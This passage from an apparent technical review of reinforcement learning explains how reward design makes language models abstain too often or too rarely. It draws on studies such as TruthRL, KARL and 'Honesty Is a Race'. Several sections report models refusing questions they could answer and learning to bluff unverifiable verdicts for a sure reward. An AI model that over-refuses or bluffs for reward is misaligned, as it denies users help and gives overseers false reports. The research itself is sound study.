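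Using one multiplier for every situation makes this harder, because a violation in one situation can raise the penalty in all of them. In *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a network to set a separate multiplier for each situation. They report that the standard update makes such a network oscillate severely, and that training it towards a target value is more stable.

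### Predicting the direction

To predict whether improvement will favour a precaution, compare what it costs with what it protects, and ask which grows faster. Suppose that, compared with skipping it, the precaution costs $c$ in reward and $d$ extra steps, prevents a fixed expected loss of $b$, and lowers the probability of the episode ending by $q$. Its net worth is roughly

$$b - c + qV - d\,\bar r$$

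The first two terms stay fixed, while the last two grow as the agent improves. If a skilled agent earns a steady $\bar r$ per step and discounts the future by $\gamma$, its future is worth about $\bar r/(1-\gamma)$. The net worth then becomes

$$(b - c) + \left(\frac{q}{1-\gamma} - d\right)\bar r$$

Improvement strengthens the case for the precaution when the second bracket is positive and weakens it when the bracket is negative. With a discount factor of 0.99, improvement strengthens the case for a two-step check if the check makes the episode more than two percentage points less likely to end.

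The delivery robot's original check prevented a loss of 1 but didn't affect the chance of the episode ending, so it was worth $1 - 2\bar r$ and became a bad choice at high reward rates. If the check also removed a 1% chance of the episode ending, it would be worth $1 - \bar r$, which is still +0.2 at a rate of 0.8. If it removed a 5% chance, it would be worth $1 + 3\bar r$, and the fast robot would have more reason to check than the slow one.

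The formula assumes that improvement raises the agent's reward rate in general. If the precaution protects something that is useful only with a particular skill, as in Li and colleagues' chain, its benefit depends on when the agent learns that skill. If every option ends the episode, as when a model either answers a question or says "I don't know", there are no later steps to protect or delay. In that case, with fixed rewards, the advantage can reverse only if the probabilities of the other answers change.

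## When training rewards and when it punishes "I don't know"

Abstention means declining to answer, for instance by replying "I don't know". It is the best-measured form of caution because researchers can count it and developers can give it its own reward. An abstention ends the episode, so whether training encourages it depends on the scores of the model's other responses to the same question.

### The break-even accuracy

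A common rule, the ternary reward, pays +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Suppose a model abstains on a question with probability $u$, and its answers are correct with probability $p$ when it does answer. An answer then earns $p - (1-p)$, or $2p-1$, on average. Abstentions earn nothing, so the value of the question is $(1-u)(2p-1)$, and the advantage of abstaining is

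$$A_{\text{abstain}} = 0 - (1-u)(2p-1) = (1-u)(1-2p)$$

The advantage of abstaining is the share of samples in which the model answers, times one minus twice its accuracy when it answers. If the model abstains 20% of the time and 30% of its answers are right, abstaining has an advantage of 0.8 × 0.4 = +0.32. Once 80% of its answers are right, at the same abstention rate, the advantage is 0.8 × (−0.6) = −0.48.

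The table keeps abstention at 20% and adds a simpler rule, the right-or-wrong reward, which pays 1 for a correct answer and 0 for everything else:

| Accuracy when answering | Abstaining, ternary reward | Wrong answer, ternary reward | Abstaining or wrong answer, right-or-wrong reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.64 | −0.36 | −0.08 |
| 30% | +0.32 | −0.68 | −0.24 |
| 50% | 0 | −1.00 | −0.40 |
| 80% | −0.48 | −1.48 | −0.64 |
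| 95% | −0.72 | −1.72 | −0.76 |

Under the ternary reward, training switches from rewarding abstention to punishing it when the model's accuracy on the questions it answers passes 50%, however often it abstains. Abstaining earns zero, and at that point correct answers start to outnumber wrong ones, so the average reward rises from below zero to above it. As in the earlier examples, the average update would change direction at the same point without a baseline.

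Under the right-or-wrong reward, the value is $(1-u)p$ and the advantage of abstaining is $-(1-u)p$. This advantage is never positive, and it is zero only if the model never answers correctly. So there is no accuracy at which training switches from rewarding abstention to punishing it. Training discourages abstention as soon as the model gets an answer right, and does so more strongly as accuracy rises. Terven and colleagues explain that any chance of being correct is better than leaving the question unanswered.

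Developers can move the crossing point. If abstaining pays $r$ and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$, the two choices break even at an accuracy of

$$p^* = \frac{r+\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

When $r=0$, the break-even accuracy is 50% for a penalty of 1, 80% for a penalty of 4 and 90% for a penalty of 9.

### Right-or-wrong rewards remove abstention

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared the two kinds of reward directly. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and let the models express uncertainty. Their right-or-wrong reward gave failures −1 instead of 0, but this doesn't change GRPO's advantages, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. A larger language model judged the answers.

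When Llama also received retrieved documents, its responses to the test questions divided as follows. The abstention figures are what remains after subtracting correct and wrong answers.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.8% | 7.7% | 43.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 60.3% | 0.2% | 39.5% |
| Ternary reward | 56.6% | 24.0% | 19.4% |

The right-or-wrong reward gave the most correct answers and almost eliminated abstention. The ternary reward halved the wrong answers and lowered correct ones by 3.7 percentage points. Averaged over four sets of questions, wrong answers fell from 47.7% under the right-or-wrong reward to 18.8% under the ternary one, and correct answers fell from 52.2% to 44.4%.

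*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same loss of abstention on Natural Questions, a set of questions that people typed into a search engine. The models had to answer from memory. The last row shows the paper's own method, discussed below.

| Training | Llama: correct | Llama: abstained | Llama: wrong | Qwen: correct | Qwen: abstained | Qwen: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% | 23.0% | 32.5% | 44.5% |
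| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% | 37.0% | 0.0% | 63.0% |
| Ternary reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% | 83.0% | 5.1% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% | 26.3% | 49.5% | 24.2% |

The Qwen results are the clearest case of harm. Before training, the model declined to answer about a third of the questions. After training, it declined none, and correct answers had risen by 14.0 percentage points and wrong answers by 18.5. Abstention fell to zero early in training, while accuracy kept rising long after that, so most of the improvement came too late to have caused the model to stop abstaining.

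A right-or-wrong reward gives abstentions and wrong answers the same advantage, yet abstentions disappear during training while wrong answers survive. This is probably because the model in effect decides whether to attempt an answer before it settles on one. An attempt earns $p$ on average and an abstention earns 0, so training favours attempts in general, including those that turn out wrong. On questions the model never gets right, the rewards favour neither attempting nor abstaining. But the same network handles all the questions, so a tendency to attempt answers can spread to these from questions it sometimes gets right.

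Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) provide evidence of such spreading in *Abstain-R1*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on a mixture of answerable questions and questions that lacked some necessary information. In one version, they left out the unanswerable questions and penalised "I don't know" on answerable ones. Wrongful refusals of answerable questions fell from 18.8% in the original model to 0.5%, but proper refusals of unanswerable questions also fell, from 9.4% to 4.4%. When training included unanswerable questions, the rate of proper refusals was 68.1%.

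Caution also spread in the other direction. In another version, training included unanswerable questions, but abstaining on an answerable one earned the same reward as a wrong answer. Abstaining could therefore never have a positive advantage on answerable questions. Wrongful refusals still rose to 36.2%, presumably because the model had learned to refuse on the unanswerable questions. Calculating the advantage for a single question shows which way that question pushes the model, but the effect of other questions can outweigh it.

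### A middle payoff can produce too much abstention

If the break-even rule describes real training, the ternary reward should produce more abstention in models that start with lower accuracy. The results of Wei, Gao and their colleagues fit this prediction well. The table gives nine cases, covering several model sizes, in which they trained and tested a model on the same set of questions. Accuracy here is the share of the model's answers that were correct before this training, leaving out abstentions.

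| Model and questions | Accuracy before training | Abstention after ternary training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B, Natural Questions | 34% | 83% |
| Qwen 7B, CRAG without documents | 39% | 66% |
| Llama 8B, Natural Questions | 41% | 54% |
| Llama 8B, CRAG without documents | 47% | 45% |
| Qwen 3B, CRAG with documents | 50% | 46% |
| Llama 3B, CRAG with documents | 51% | 30% |
| Llama 8B, CRAG with documents | 53% | 24% |
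| Qwen 7B, CRAG with documents | 56% | 32% |
| Qwen 32B, CRAG with documents | 67% | 24% |

The order is close to what the rule predicts, although nine cases from two research groups can't establish the exact relationship. The rule applies to each question separately, so a model that is right about half the time overall can learn to answer the questions it knows and decline the rest.

Whether training rewards "I don't know" depends on the accuracy the grader measures. When Wei and colleagues replaced their language-model judge with a program that looked for an exact match to the reference answer, the program marked many correct answers wrong. The model learned to abstain on about 96% of questions and got essentially none right. A strict grader can push measured accuracy below 50% even if true accuracy is well above it.

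Gao and colleagues call the extreme case the "abstention trap". Early in training, many groups of responses contain only wrong answers and abstentions. In a group with six wrong answers and two abstentions, the ternary rewards average −0.75. GRPO subtracts this average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives each abstention an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. A right-or-wrong reward would give all eight responses the same score, so the group would have no effect. Gao and colleagues sampled groups from both models and found that groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common type among those that affect abstention.

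In early-training experiments, the ternary reward lowered accuracy at every batch size tested. At the smallest, 64, Llama quickly reached 100% abstention. Every response in every group then earned 0, so the rewards no longer produced any updates. By the break-even rule, encouraging abstention was right for each question the model was failing at the time. Accuracy fell because the model carried abstention over to questions it could answer or might have learned to answer. On a set of difficult reasoning puzzles outside the training data, Llama's abstentions rose from 2.1% to 28.1% after ternary training, and its correct answers fell from 64.3% to 53.4%.

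KARL replaces the fixed payoff with one that depends on whether any response in the group is correct. If at least one is, correct responses earn +1, and abstentions and wrong answers both earn −1. If none is, abstentions earn +1 and wrong answers earn −1. This rule discourages abstention at a much lower accuracy than the ternary reward does. If a model always answers and is right 30% of the time, 94% of groups of eight contain a correct answer, and an abstention in any of those groups would earn −1. The ternary reward would still favour abstaining at that accuracy.

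Training then has two stages. In the first, half the questions use the group-dependent rule and the other half use a right-or-wrong reward, so that groups of failures don't push the model towards abstaining. In the second, all the questions use the group-dependent rule. After the first stage, Llama answered 50.6% of Natural Questions correctly and abstained on 18.0%. After the second, it answered 42.7% correctly and abstained on 40.6%, and wrong answers had fallen from 31.4% to 16.7%. Using the group-dependent rule throughout gave only 36.0% correct answers.

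Another version used the right-or-wrong reward for all questions in the first stage. Abstention fell to zero and stayed there throughout the second stage, even though abstaining now earned +1 on questions the model couldn't answer. The model no longer produced any abstentions for the new reward to reinforce. This is the most discouraging result in these studies for a developer who hopes to restore caution after training for accuracy.

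### Changing the payoff for abstaining

In *Rewarding Intellectual Humility*, Jha, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B and Qwen3-4B on multiple-choice medical questions with four possible answers and an "I don't know" option. They varied the reward for choosing "I don't know" while keeping +1 for correct answers and −1 for wrong ones. Before training, 48% of Granite's answers and 71% of Qwen's were right.

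| Payoff for abstaining | Break-even accuracy | Granite abstains | Qwen abstains |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 50% | 78% | 16% |
| +0.3 | 65% | 100% | 41% |

Granite's abstentions jumped from 7% to 78% as the break-even accuracy passed the model's starting accuracy. Qwen started above every break-even accuracy in the table, and its abstentions rose much more gradually. At a payoff of −0.5 for abstaining, a random guess among four options breaks even, and neither model abstained at all. The test set had only about 100 questions, but these differences are far larger than the sampling error.

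The payoff had no such effect where the model hardly ever abstained before training. On open-ended mathematics problems, Granite answered "I don't know" 0.03% of the time before training and never after training with a payoff of −0.25. Jha and colleagues got around this by first training it to imitate examples that included abstentions. After it was then trained with a payoff of −0.5, it abstained on 39% of problems. Compared with before any training, wrong answers fell from 54% to 26%, and correct answers fell from 46% to 35%.

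In other experiments, the payoff for abstaining had almost no effect on how often models answered. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, trained three models on three sets of factual questions with abstention payoffs of −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to break-even accuracies of 25%, 50% and 75%. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, the share of questions answered varied by less than five percentage points across the payoffs. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, answered 73.9%, 72.7% and 72.7% of the TriviaQA general-knowledge questions.

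GRPO's division by the standard deviation may explain this. In a group with two abstentions and six wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of +1.73 whether its reward is −0.5, 0 or +0.5, because the division cancels the size of the gap between the two rewards. The same happens when a group contains only abstentions and correct answers. The reward for abstaining affects the advantages only in groups that contain all three outcomes. Such groups should be more common with multiple-choice questions, where even guesses are sometimes right, than with factual questions where a model's answers are either all right or all wrong. This is an inference from the formula, and the experiments didn't test it.

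### An agent that learns to refuse before it learns to search

In search agents, even a small reward can cause a collapse. Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *To Answer or to Abstain*, trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions by searching Wikipedia in several steps. A correct answer received a reward of 1, a wrong one 0, and a refusal a fixed amount. One set of runs started reinforcement learning from the ordinary model, while the other first trained the model to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model.

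| Payoff for refusing | Ordinary start: correct | Ordinary start: refused | After imitation: correct | After imitation: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 49.3% | 1.7% | 55.2% | 1.2% |
| 0.05 | 0.0% | 99.9% | not tested | not tested |
| 0.2 | 0.0% | 92.1% | 48.8% | 23.9% |
| 0.8 | not tested | not tested | 42.6% | 44.1% |

With a reward of 0.05 for refusing, refusing should be worthwhile only on questions the agent answers correctly less than 5% of the time. The agent that received no reward for refusing reached 49.3%, so a skilled agent would do far better by answering most questions. But an agent that has not yet learned to search may well be below 5%, and then refusing has a positive advantage from the first update. It soon stops searching, so it never gets the practice that would make searching worthwhile. Similarly, in the chain task in the previous section, stopping early earned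 more reward until the agent had learned what to do further along. Imitation prevents the collapse into refusing by raising the agent's accuracy above 5% before reinforcement learning begins.

When unanswerable questions made up 30% of the training data, the agent with an ordinary start refused 52.2% of test questions, while the one that had learned by imitation refused 1.8%.

As a remedy, Zhang, Fan and colleagues set a separate refusal reward for each question. They first estimate the probability $p_0$ that a model trained without abstention answers the question correctly, then set the reward for refusing to $1 - p_0^{\gamma}$. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the reward is 0.45 for a question with a 5% success rate and 0.04 for one with an 80% success rate. They lower the reward when the agent refuses more often than expected and raise it when the agent refuses too rarely. With the ordinary start,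 the agent now refused 24.6% of questions and answered 45.9% correctly. After imitation, it refused 19.2%, and 66.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 55.9% when refusing earned no reward.

### A payoff that moves with accuracy

The reward for abstaining can also vary with the model's accuracy during training. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, start from the ternary reward and derive a reward of $1 - 2\hat p$ for abstaining, where $\hat p$ is the share of the group's attempts that are correct. This reward is +1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

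This doesn't move the crossing point. An attempt still earns $2p-1$ on average, so with accurate estimates the advantage of abstaining becomes

$$(1-u)\big[(1-2p)-(2p-1)\big] = 2(1-u)(1-2p)$$

This is twice the advantage under the ternary reward, and it changes sign at the same 50% accuracy. The moving payoff therefore favours abstention more strongly below 50% and discourages it more strongly above 50%.

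Using this payoff directly in GRPO raises the group's average reward on hard questions, which lowers the advantage of the rare correct answer. In a test by Pan and colleagues, this version was 0.76 points less accurate than the ternary reward. Their final method therefore calculates the usual ternary advantages and then adds $1-2\hat p$ to those of the abstentions only. An abstention's ternary advantage always has the same sign as $1-2\hat p$, so this addition also doesn't change whether training rewards or punishes abstaining.

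The gains were small. The final method had a better combined score for proper and improper abstentions than the ternary reward on 17 of 31 test sets, close to what chance would give. Each method had one training run of 20 updates.

### Does abstention rise and then fall?

Under the break-even rule, abstention should become more likely and then less likely on a question the model gradually learns. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to showing this. For short questions, the reward is 1 for a correct answer, 0.1 for a refusal, 0 for a wrong answer and −0.2 for a response in the wrong format. A refusal therefore has a higher expected reward than a properly formatted answer only if the answer has less than a 10% chance of being right.

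Wang and colleagues trained a model called MiMo-7B for 140 updates and tracked its performance on TriviaQA. Before update 40, the share of wrong answers dropped steeply while accuracy rose only slightly. Accuracy began to climb only after the share of wrong answers had levelled off. They conclude that a model learns to refuse much faster than it learns to answer correctly.

The paper doesn't discuss how refusals changed after update 40, but its other figures suggest a decline. Every response is correct, wrong or a failure to answer, so if correct answers increase while wrong ones stay level, failures to answer must decrease. Before training, 36.5% of MiMo's responses were correct and 61.5% were wrong. At the end, 43% to 46% were correct and 27% to 28% were wrong, depending on how the training treated the model's reasoning. If wrong answers had already reached their final level by update 40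 and accuracy had hardly moved, about 36% of responses were neither correct nor wrong at that point, compared with 26% to 30% at the end. Most of these were probably refusals, though responses with no usable answer would count too.

Refusals seem to have fallen by 6 to 10 points after their peak, as the rule would predict for questions whose accuracy rose past 10%. But the model may also have refused too often at first, having learned to refuse on unanswerable mathematics problems in the same training data, before further training corrected this. In that case, refusing could have had a negative advantage on those questions throughout. Either way, correct answers seem to have replaced the lost refusals, since the share of wrong answers stayed level.

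The refusals also depended on the prompt. In a separate experiment, Wang and colleagues included an instruction to say "I don't know" in only half of the training prompts and left it out of all the test prompts. The model then refused none of the unanswerable questions. A low abstention rate can therefore result from a prompt that lacks this instruction, even if training taught the model to abstain.

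### Which abstentions are worth keeping

A model should stop saying "I don't know" to a question once it has learned the answer. It is harmful if the model also stops saying it to questions it still gets wrong. An overall abstention rate can't distinguish these two cases, but several of these studies also used a measure that can.

Wei and colleagues looked separately at difficult CRAG questions that almost none of their trained models answered correctly. With the ternary reward, Llama abstained on 84.5% of them and got the other 15.5% wrong. With the right-or-wrong reward, it got nearly all of them wrong. This is strong evidence that training for accuracy alone removes useful abstention, and that a ternary reward can preserve it.

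Liang and colleagues build the difference between proper and improper refusals into their questions, and they find that the two can disappear together. But getting better at mathematics doesn't make a question with missing information answerable, so such questions can't show how abstention changes as a model learns an answer.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues instead checked whether the starting model had answered each question correctly. Of the questions that the ternary-trained models declined, the starting model had got 84% wrong on average. In the other 16%, training had replaced a correct answer with an abstention. A filter outside the model did about as well (85%) by withholding answers whose meaning varied most between repeated attempts. But the model learned more during training, so some abstentions that look justified by this check may be on questions it could now answer.

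A better method is to make the trained model answer the questions it has declined. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) did this with 500 questions the model was good at. After training, the model's chance of answering was below 1% on at least half of them, but when made to answer, it was still right 94% to 97% of the time. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) similarly reports models that, under a large penalty for errors, refused mathematics problems the starting model had solved in all eight attempts.

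These measurements point to two different problems. With a right-or-wrong reward, useful abstention disappears. The advantage of abstaining is never positive, even before the baseline rises, and the pressure against abstaining grows as the model improves. With a ternary reward, the advantage turns from positive to negative as accuracy rises, but on each question this happens only when the model is right more than half the time. The larger problem in these experiments was too much abstention, often early in training.

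The reversal can still be harmful if the break-even accuracy is lower than users would want. At 60% accuracy, the ternary reward discourages "I don't know" even though two in five answers are wrong. That error rate may be acceptable in a quiz but not in medicine. A developer who wants the model to answer only when it is at least 90% sure needs a penalty of 9 for wrong answers, and a model that starts well below 90% accuracy may then learn to refuse every question.

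None of these studies followed individual questions through training to see whether abstention rose while the model was failing and fell once its accuracy passed the break-even point. Such a test would need to make the model answer each question at regular intervals, even those it would decline, and compare its accuracy with its abstention rate. It would also need questions the model never learns, to show whether abstention on those falls at the same time.

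## When improvement and suppression race each other

The search agent in the previous section learned to refuse questions before it learned to search, and then stopped practising. An agent that could already search kept answering under the same reward. *Honesty Is a Race*, by Bottman and Oblomkov, studies this kind of timing and uses a control to separate the effect of improvement from the effect of the rewards.

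### A sure payment against a skill

Suppose a model judges whether a Python function is correct. If it says "buggy", it must also give a counterexample, an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Nothing can confirm "correct" in the same way, because a function can pass every test and still contain a bug. The model gets a reward of $b$ for "correct" whether or not it is true, $r$ for "buggy" with a working counterexample, and 0 if the counterexample doesn't work. When the function is buggy, the model always gets $b$ for bluffing "correct", but gets $r$ for an honest "buggy" only if its counterexample works.

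If a fraction $p$ of the model's counterexamples work, the average reward for an attempt is $pr$. Because there are only two verdicts, an attempt's advantage has the same sign as $pr - b$, and a rising baseline alone can't change that sign. If the rewards are fixed, only a change in $p$ can. Training can therefore discourage attempts at first and encourage them later, as the model gets better at finding counterexamples, provided it is still making attempts by then.

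The training data also contains correct programs, on which "correct" is the right verdict. One network judges all the programs, so learning to say "correct" about these makes the model more likely to say it about buggy ones too. The researchers work out the combined effect for small updates, replacing the overlap between any two programs' gradients with an average. An update then makes the model more honest about buggy programs exactly when

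$$W_t\,(\tilde p\,r - b) > s\,W_o\,c$$

Here $\tilde p$ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. If the model says "buggy" with probability $h$, the program's weight is $h(1-h)$, which is 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely and 0 when the verdict is always the same. $W_t$ is the total weight of the buggy programs and $W_o$ that of the correct ones. On a correct program, the wrong verdict gets $c$ less reward than the right one. The spillover $s$ is how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, relative to an update on another buggy program. It would be 0 if an update on a correct program had no effect on buggy ones, and 1 if the model treated every program alike.

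Dividing both sides by $W_t b$ gives $\tilde p r/b > 1+\kappa$, where $\kappa = s W_o c/(W_t b)$ is the extra margin that attempts need to overcome the pull of the correct programs. For the code model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, the two weights were nearly equal, $c$ equalled $b$, and $s$ was 0.89, so $\kappa$ was about 0.92. An attempt therefore had to earn about 1.9 times as much as a bluff for honesty to rise from the first update.

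Both sides of the inequality move during training. Practice raises $\tilde p$ because only working counterexamples are rewarded. $\kappa$ falls as the model settles on a single verdict for nearly all the correct programs, since those programs then contribute almost no weight. Once $\kappa$ is close to zero, the inequality reduces to comparing $pr$ with $b$.

### Runs just below the threshold

Most of the experiments replace code with Datalog, a simple logic language. A 3-billion-parameter model, Qwen2.5-3B, reads some facts and rules and decides whether a goal statement follows from them. It supports "derivable" with a proof and "underivable" with a list of everything that does follow, and a program can check either. The researchers gave a reward of 0.6 for answering "derivable" without a valid proof, to mimic the unverifiable "correct". They measured honesty as the share of underivable puzzles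 that the model calls underivable.

In the control, called the lottery, "underivable" earned $r$ at random, with a probability equal to the model's success rate before training, whether or not the list was valid. The average reward therefore matched that of the checked reward at the start, but getting better did not raise it.

The table shows runs that began with attempts earning slightly less than bluffs. The starting ratio is $pr/b$, with $p$ measured before this training. Runs lasted 160 updates, except those with a starting ratio of 0.93, which lasted 100.

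| Puzzles | Starting ratio | Honesty at the end, checked | Honesty at the end, lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-level proofs | 0.95 | 68% to 85% (four runs) | 0% to 1% (four runs) |
| Two-level proofs | 0.93 | 76% and 35% | 0% (one run) |
| Three-level proofs | 0.92 | 20%, 36% and 47% | 0% to 0.2% (three runs) |

The checked runs at a ratio of 0.95 all recovered, but only after honesty had dropped to between 6% and 48%. At that ratio, an attempt earns the same average reward as a bluff once 81% of attempts succeed. The model's success rate on new puzzles rose from 77% to 86% or 87%, so attempts went from earning less than bluffs to earning more. In the training samples, attempts late in the run were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and only about one of those points came from the model avoiding hard puzzles.

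The lottery runs began with the same average rewards and still collapsed, so the recovery is good evidence that rising skill can restore a behaviour that training has started to suppress. But rising skill can make up only a small gap, since every checked run with a starting ratio of 0.80 also collapsed.

The researchers also built a simulation of the race, with constants fitted to runs at other ratios. Before training the three-level model at 0.92, they recorded a prediction that each checked run had a 4% to 13% chance of ending at least 60% honest, and none did. For the two-level model at 0.93, the simulation gave a 15% or 59% chance of success, depending on how it represented the optimiser, and one of the two runs succeeded. So two runs with the same reward can end differently by chance near the threshold. Across all seven combinations of model and task, no run with a starting ratio above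 1 had collapsed when it ended.

One of those combinations was abstention, where the roles are reversed because "I don't know" earns a fixed reward and answering takes skill. Qwen2.5-1.5B began with 70% accuracy on school mathematics problems. With a penalty of about 2.9 for a wrong answer, answering earns more reward on average than abstaining only above 75% accuracy, so abstaining had the advantage at first. The model passed 75% within 40 updates and was still answering 94% of new problems at the end. With a penalty of about 9.4, it needed 90% accuracy but reached only 77% to 80%, and it ended up abstaining on at least 99% of problems.

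This result is weaker than the one for Datalog because there was only one run at the lower penalty and no lottery control. It still shows that improvement doesn't protect every kind of good behaviour, since here growing skill favoured answering over caution.

### The early dip, and the cost of overpaying

When the ratio is above 1 but below $1+\kappa$, honesty should fall at first and recover once the other prompts have settled. Checked Datalog runs with two-level proofs did this at starting ratios of 1.07 and 1.25. Honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%. The two sides of the inequality became equal after 11 to 18 updates, but honesty in the training samples kept falling until about update 30. Momentum causes part of this delay, because the optimiser keeps moving partly in the direction of earlier updates.

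The dip was far deeper on code. At a ratio of 1.25, the share of buggy programs that Qwen2.5-Coder-3B called buggy fell from 66% to zero, then recovered to 39% by update 100. For Phi-3.5-mini, the share fell from 65% to 7%, then recovered to 49% by update 200. A developer who stopped either run at update 40 would have concluded that the reward had permanently eliminated honest verdicts.

When the researchers removed the correct programs from the coder's training data, the dip disappeared. After ten updates the model called 92% of buggy programs buggy, compared with 26% in the ordinary run. But nothing in training now kept the model calling correct programs correct, and by update 30 it was calling all of them buggy too.

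Spillover also limits how much a developer can usefully reward the honest verdict. At a starting ratio of 2, both code models recognised correct programs about as often after training as before. At a ratio of 3, the share of correct programs recognised fell from 80% to 45% for the coder and from 74% to 52% for Phi, even though both became better at flagging buggy programs. An earlier estimate from the measured gradients put the limit at about 2.2, between the two ratios tested. Each model had only one run at each ratio, so the limit's exact value is less certain than its existence.

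### Generous first, then strict

If skill and settled prompts both protect honest attempts, a reward that would eliminate those attempts early in training might be safe later. To test this, the researchers first trained the model on three-level puzzles for 200 updates, with a reward given only for valid proofs and valid lists. Its success rate on underivable puzzles rose from 66% to 77%. They then switched to the strict reward from the table, under which the ratio was 0.92 for the untrained model and 1.07 for the improved one.

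In three runs, the improved model stayed at least 67% honest throughout and ended between 78% and 82%. The model trained under the strict reward from the start fell to between 4% and 15% honest and ended between 20% and 47%. The final reward was the same for both, so the difference must come from what the improved model had learned before training under that reward. However, all three successful runs started from the same improved model, which had received 200 extra updates.

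A smaller experiment with two-level puzzles helps separate skill from the other effects of the generous phase. Two copies of the model trained for 100 updates at a ratio of 3, one with the checker and one with the lottery. Both were almost perfectly honest afterwards, but the checker copy had a success rate of 87% and the lottery copy 76%. Both then continued training with the checked reward, set at amounts that had given the original model a ratio of 0.95. The more skilled copy stayed between 89% and 99% honest, while the other dropped to 29% before recovering to 83%.

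Even the more skilled copy began bluffing again after the change, in up to about 8% of its samples. The bluffs then declined because attempts now earned more reward on average. The generous phase had therefore left the model still able to bluff but made bluffing the worse choice.

### How abstention spreads to questions the model can answer

In these Datalog runs, the pull from other prompts faded while the model was still making some attempts. Che and colleagues study a case where abstention spreads too fast for this to happen. A correct answer earns +1, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −4.5, so answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when accuracy is above about 82%. In their training data, 80% of the questions are hard, with accuracies of 15% to 35%, and 20% are easy, with accuracies of at least 90%.

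Suppose answers are typically correct 25% of the time on hard questions and 95% of the time on easy ones. Answering a hard question then earns $0.25 - 0.75 \times 4.5 = -3.1$ on average, and answering an easy one earns about +0.7, so the best policy refuses the hard questions and answers the easy ones. Che and colleagues prove that training finds this policy if each question has its own adjustable logit and the KL penalty is weak.

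However, a network shares its parameters across questions. Consider a parameter that makes the model more willing to answer everything. Training pushes it by the average over the mixture, $0.8 \times (-3.1) + 0.2 \times 0.7$, or about −2.3. The parameter falls, and the model answers easy questions less often even though answering them has a positive advantage. The network could compensate by learning to distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but if its internal signal of difficulty can shift the decision by only a limited amount, the shared tendency to abstain can outweigh that signal. The collapse requires shared parameters, a mixture on which answering everything loses reward, and a model that samples abstention during training.

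*Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (Ding, 2026) tests a shared tendency directly in a different setting, where the model is rewarded for answers that match the majority of its own samples. As the number of questions grows, the parameters specific to each question receive a smaller share of the training signal, while a parameter that moves all the answers together still receives signal from every question. In a small Transformer, removing this shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought the collapse back. The reward doesn't include abstentions or penalties for errors, so the experiment supports the idea of spillover but doesn't test the specific prediction about refusals.

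### Why the KL penalty doesn't pull the model back

A KL penalty should discourage a model that originally answered nearly everything from refusing nearly everything. To see why it fails, consider one question and let $v$ be the logit for answering minus the logit for refusing, so that the model answers with probability $P = 1/(1+e^{-v})$. The average update moves $v$ at the rate

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = P(1-P)\,\big[m - \beta\,(v-v_0)\big]$$

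where $m$ is the average reward for answering, $v_0$ is the value of $v$ before training and $\beta$ is the weight of the KL penalty. The factor $P(1-P)$ multiplies both the reward's push and the penalty's pull. It is 0.25 when the model answers half the time and about 0.0001 when it answers once in 10,000 attempts.

Suppose $\beta = 0.001$, $m = -3.1$, and the model starts by answering 88% of the time, so $v_0$ is about 2. By the time it answers once in 10,000 attempts, $v$ has fallen to about −9.2. The KL term inside the brackets is then only 0.011, or 0.4% of the reward term, and the shared factor makes both terms about 10,000 times smaller. The total penalty is also small. For refusing every time instead of 12% of the time, it is about 2.1 before multiplying by $\beta$ and about 0.002 after.

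The same factor determines how fast the model stops answering. When $P$ is small, $v$ falls at a rate of about $P|m|$, so $P$ falls at a rate of about $P^2|m|$, which gives $P \approx 1/(|m|t)$. The average reward, $mP$, is then about $-1/t$. It rises towards zero as the model answers less and less often, so a developer who looked only at the reward curve would see what looks like steady progress.

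Che and colleagues prove a version of this law for questions that share parameters, up to logarithmic factors and for a long but limited period. Here the value rises from below zero towards zero without any increase in skill, because the model has stopped losing points. The average advantage of abstaining stays positive until the end of that period.

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, found similar collapses in mazes. An agent received a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, a smaller reward for reaching an easily accessible safe square, and nothing for hitting a wall or running out of time. When the reward for the safe square was 0.4, agents trained with GRPO or RLOO headed there every time within a few updates and no longer solved any mazes. RLOO agents all but stopped using the safe square when its reward was 0.1, and collapsed to using it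 at every tested reward of 0.3 or more.

Arora and colleagues observed that RLOO could learn a useful policy when the reward for the safe option was below the agent's current success rate, which fits the idea of a race between improvement and suppression. They therefore also tried a reward that rose with the success rate. A similar adjustment on mathematics problems could make a language model stop abstaining, so tying the reward to the success rate doesn't reliably preserve both behaviours.

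### When normalisation erases the penalty

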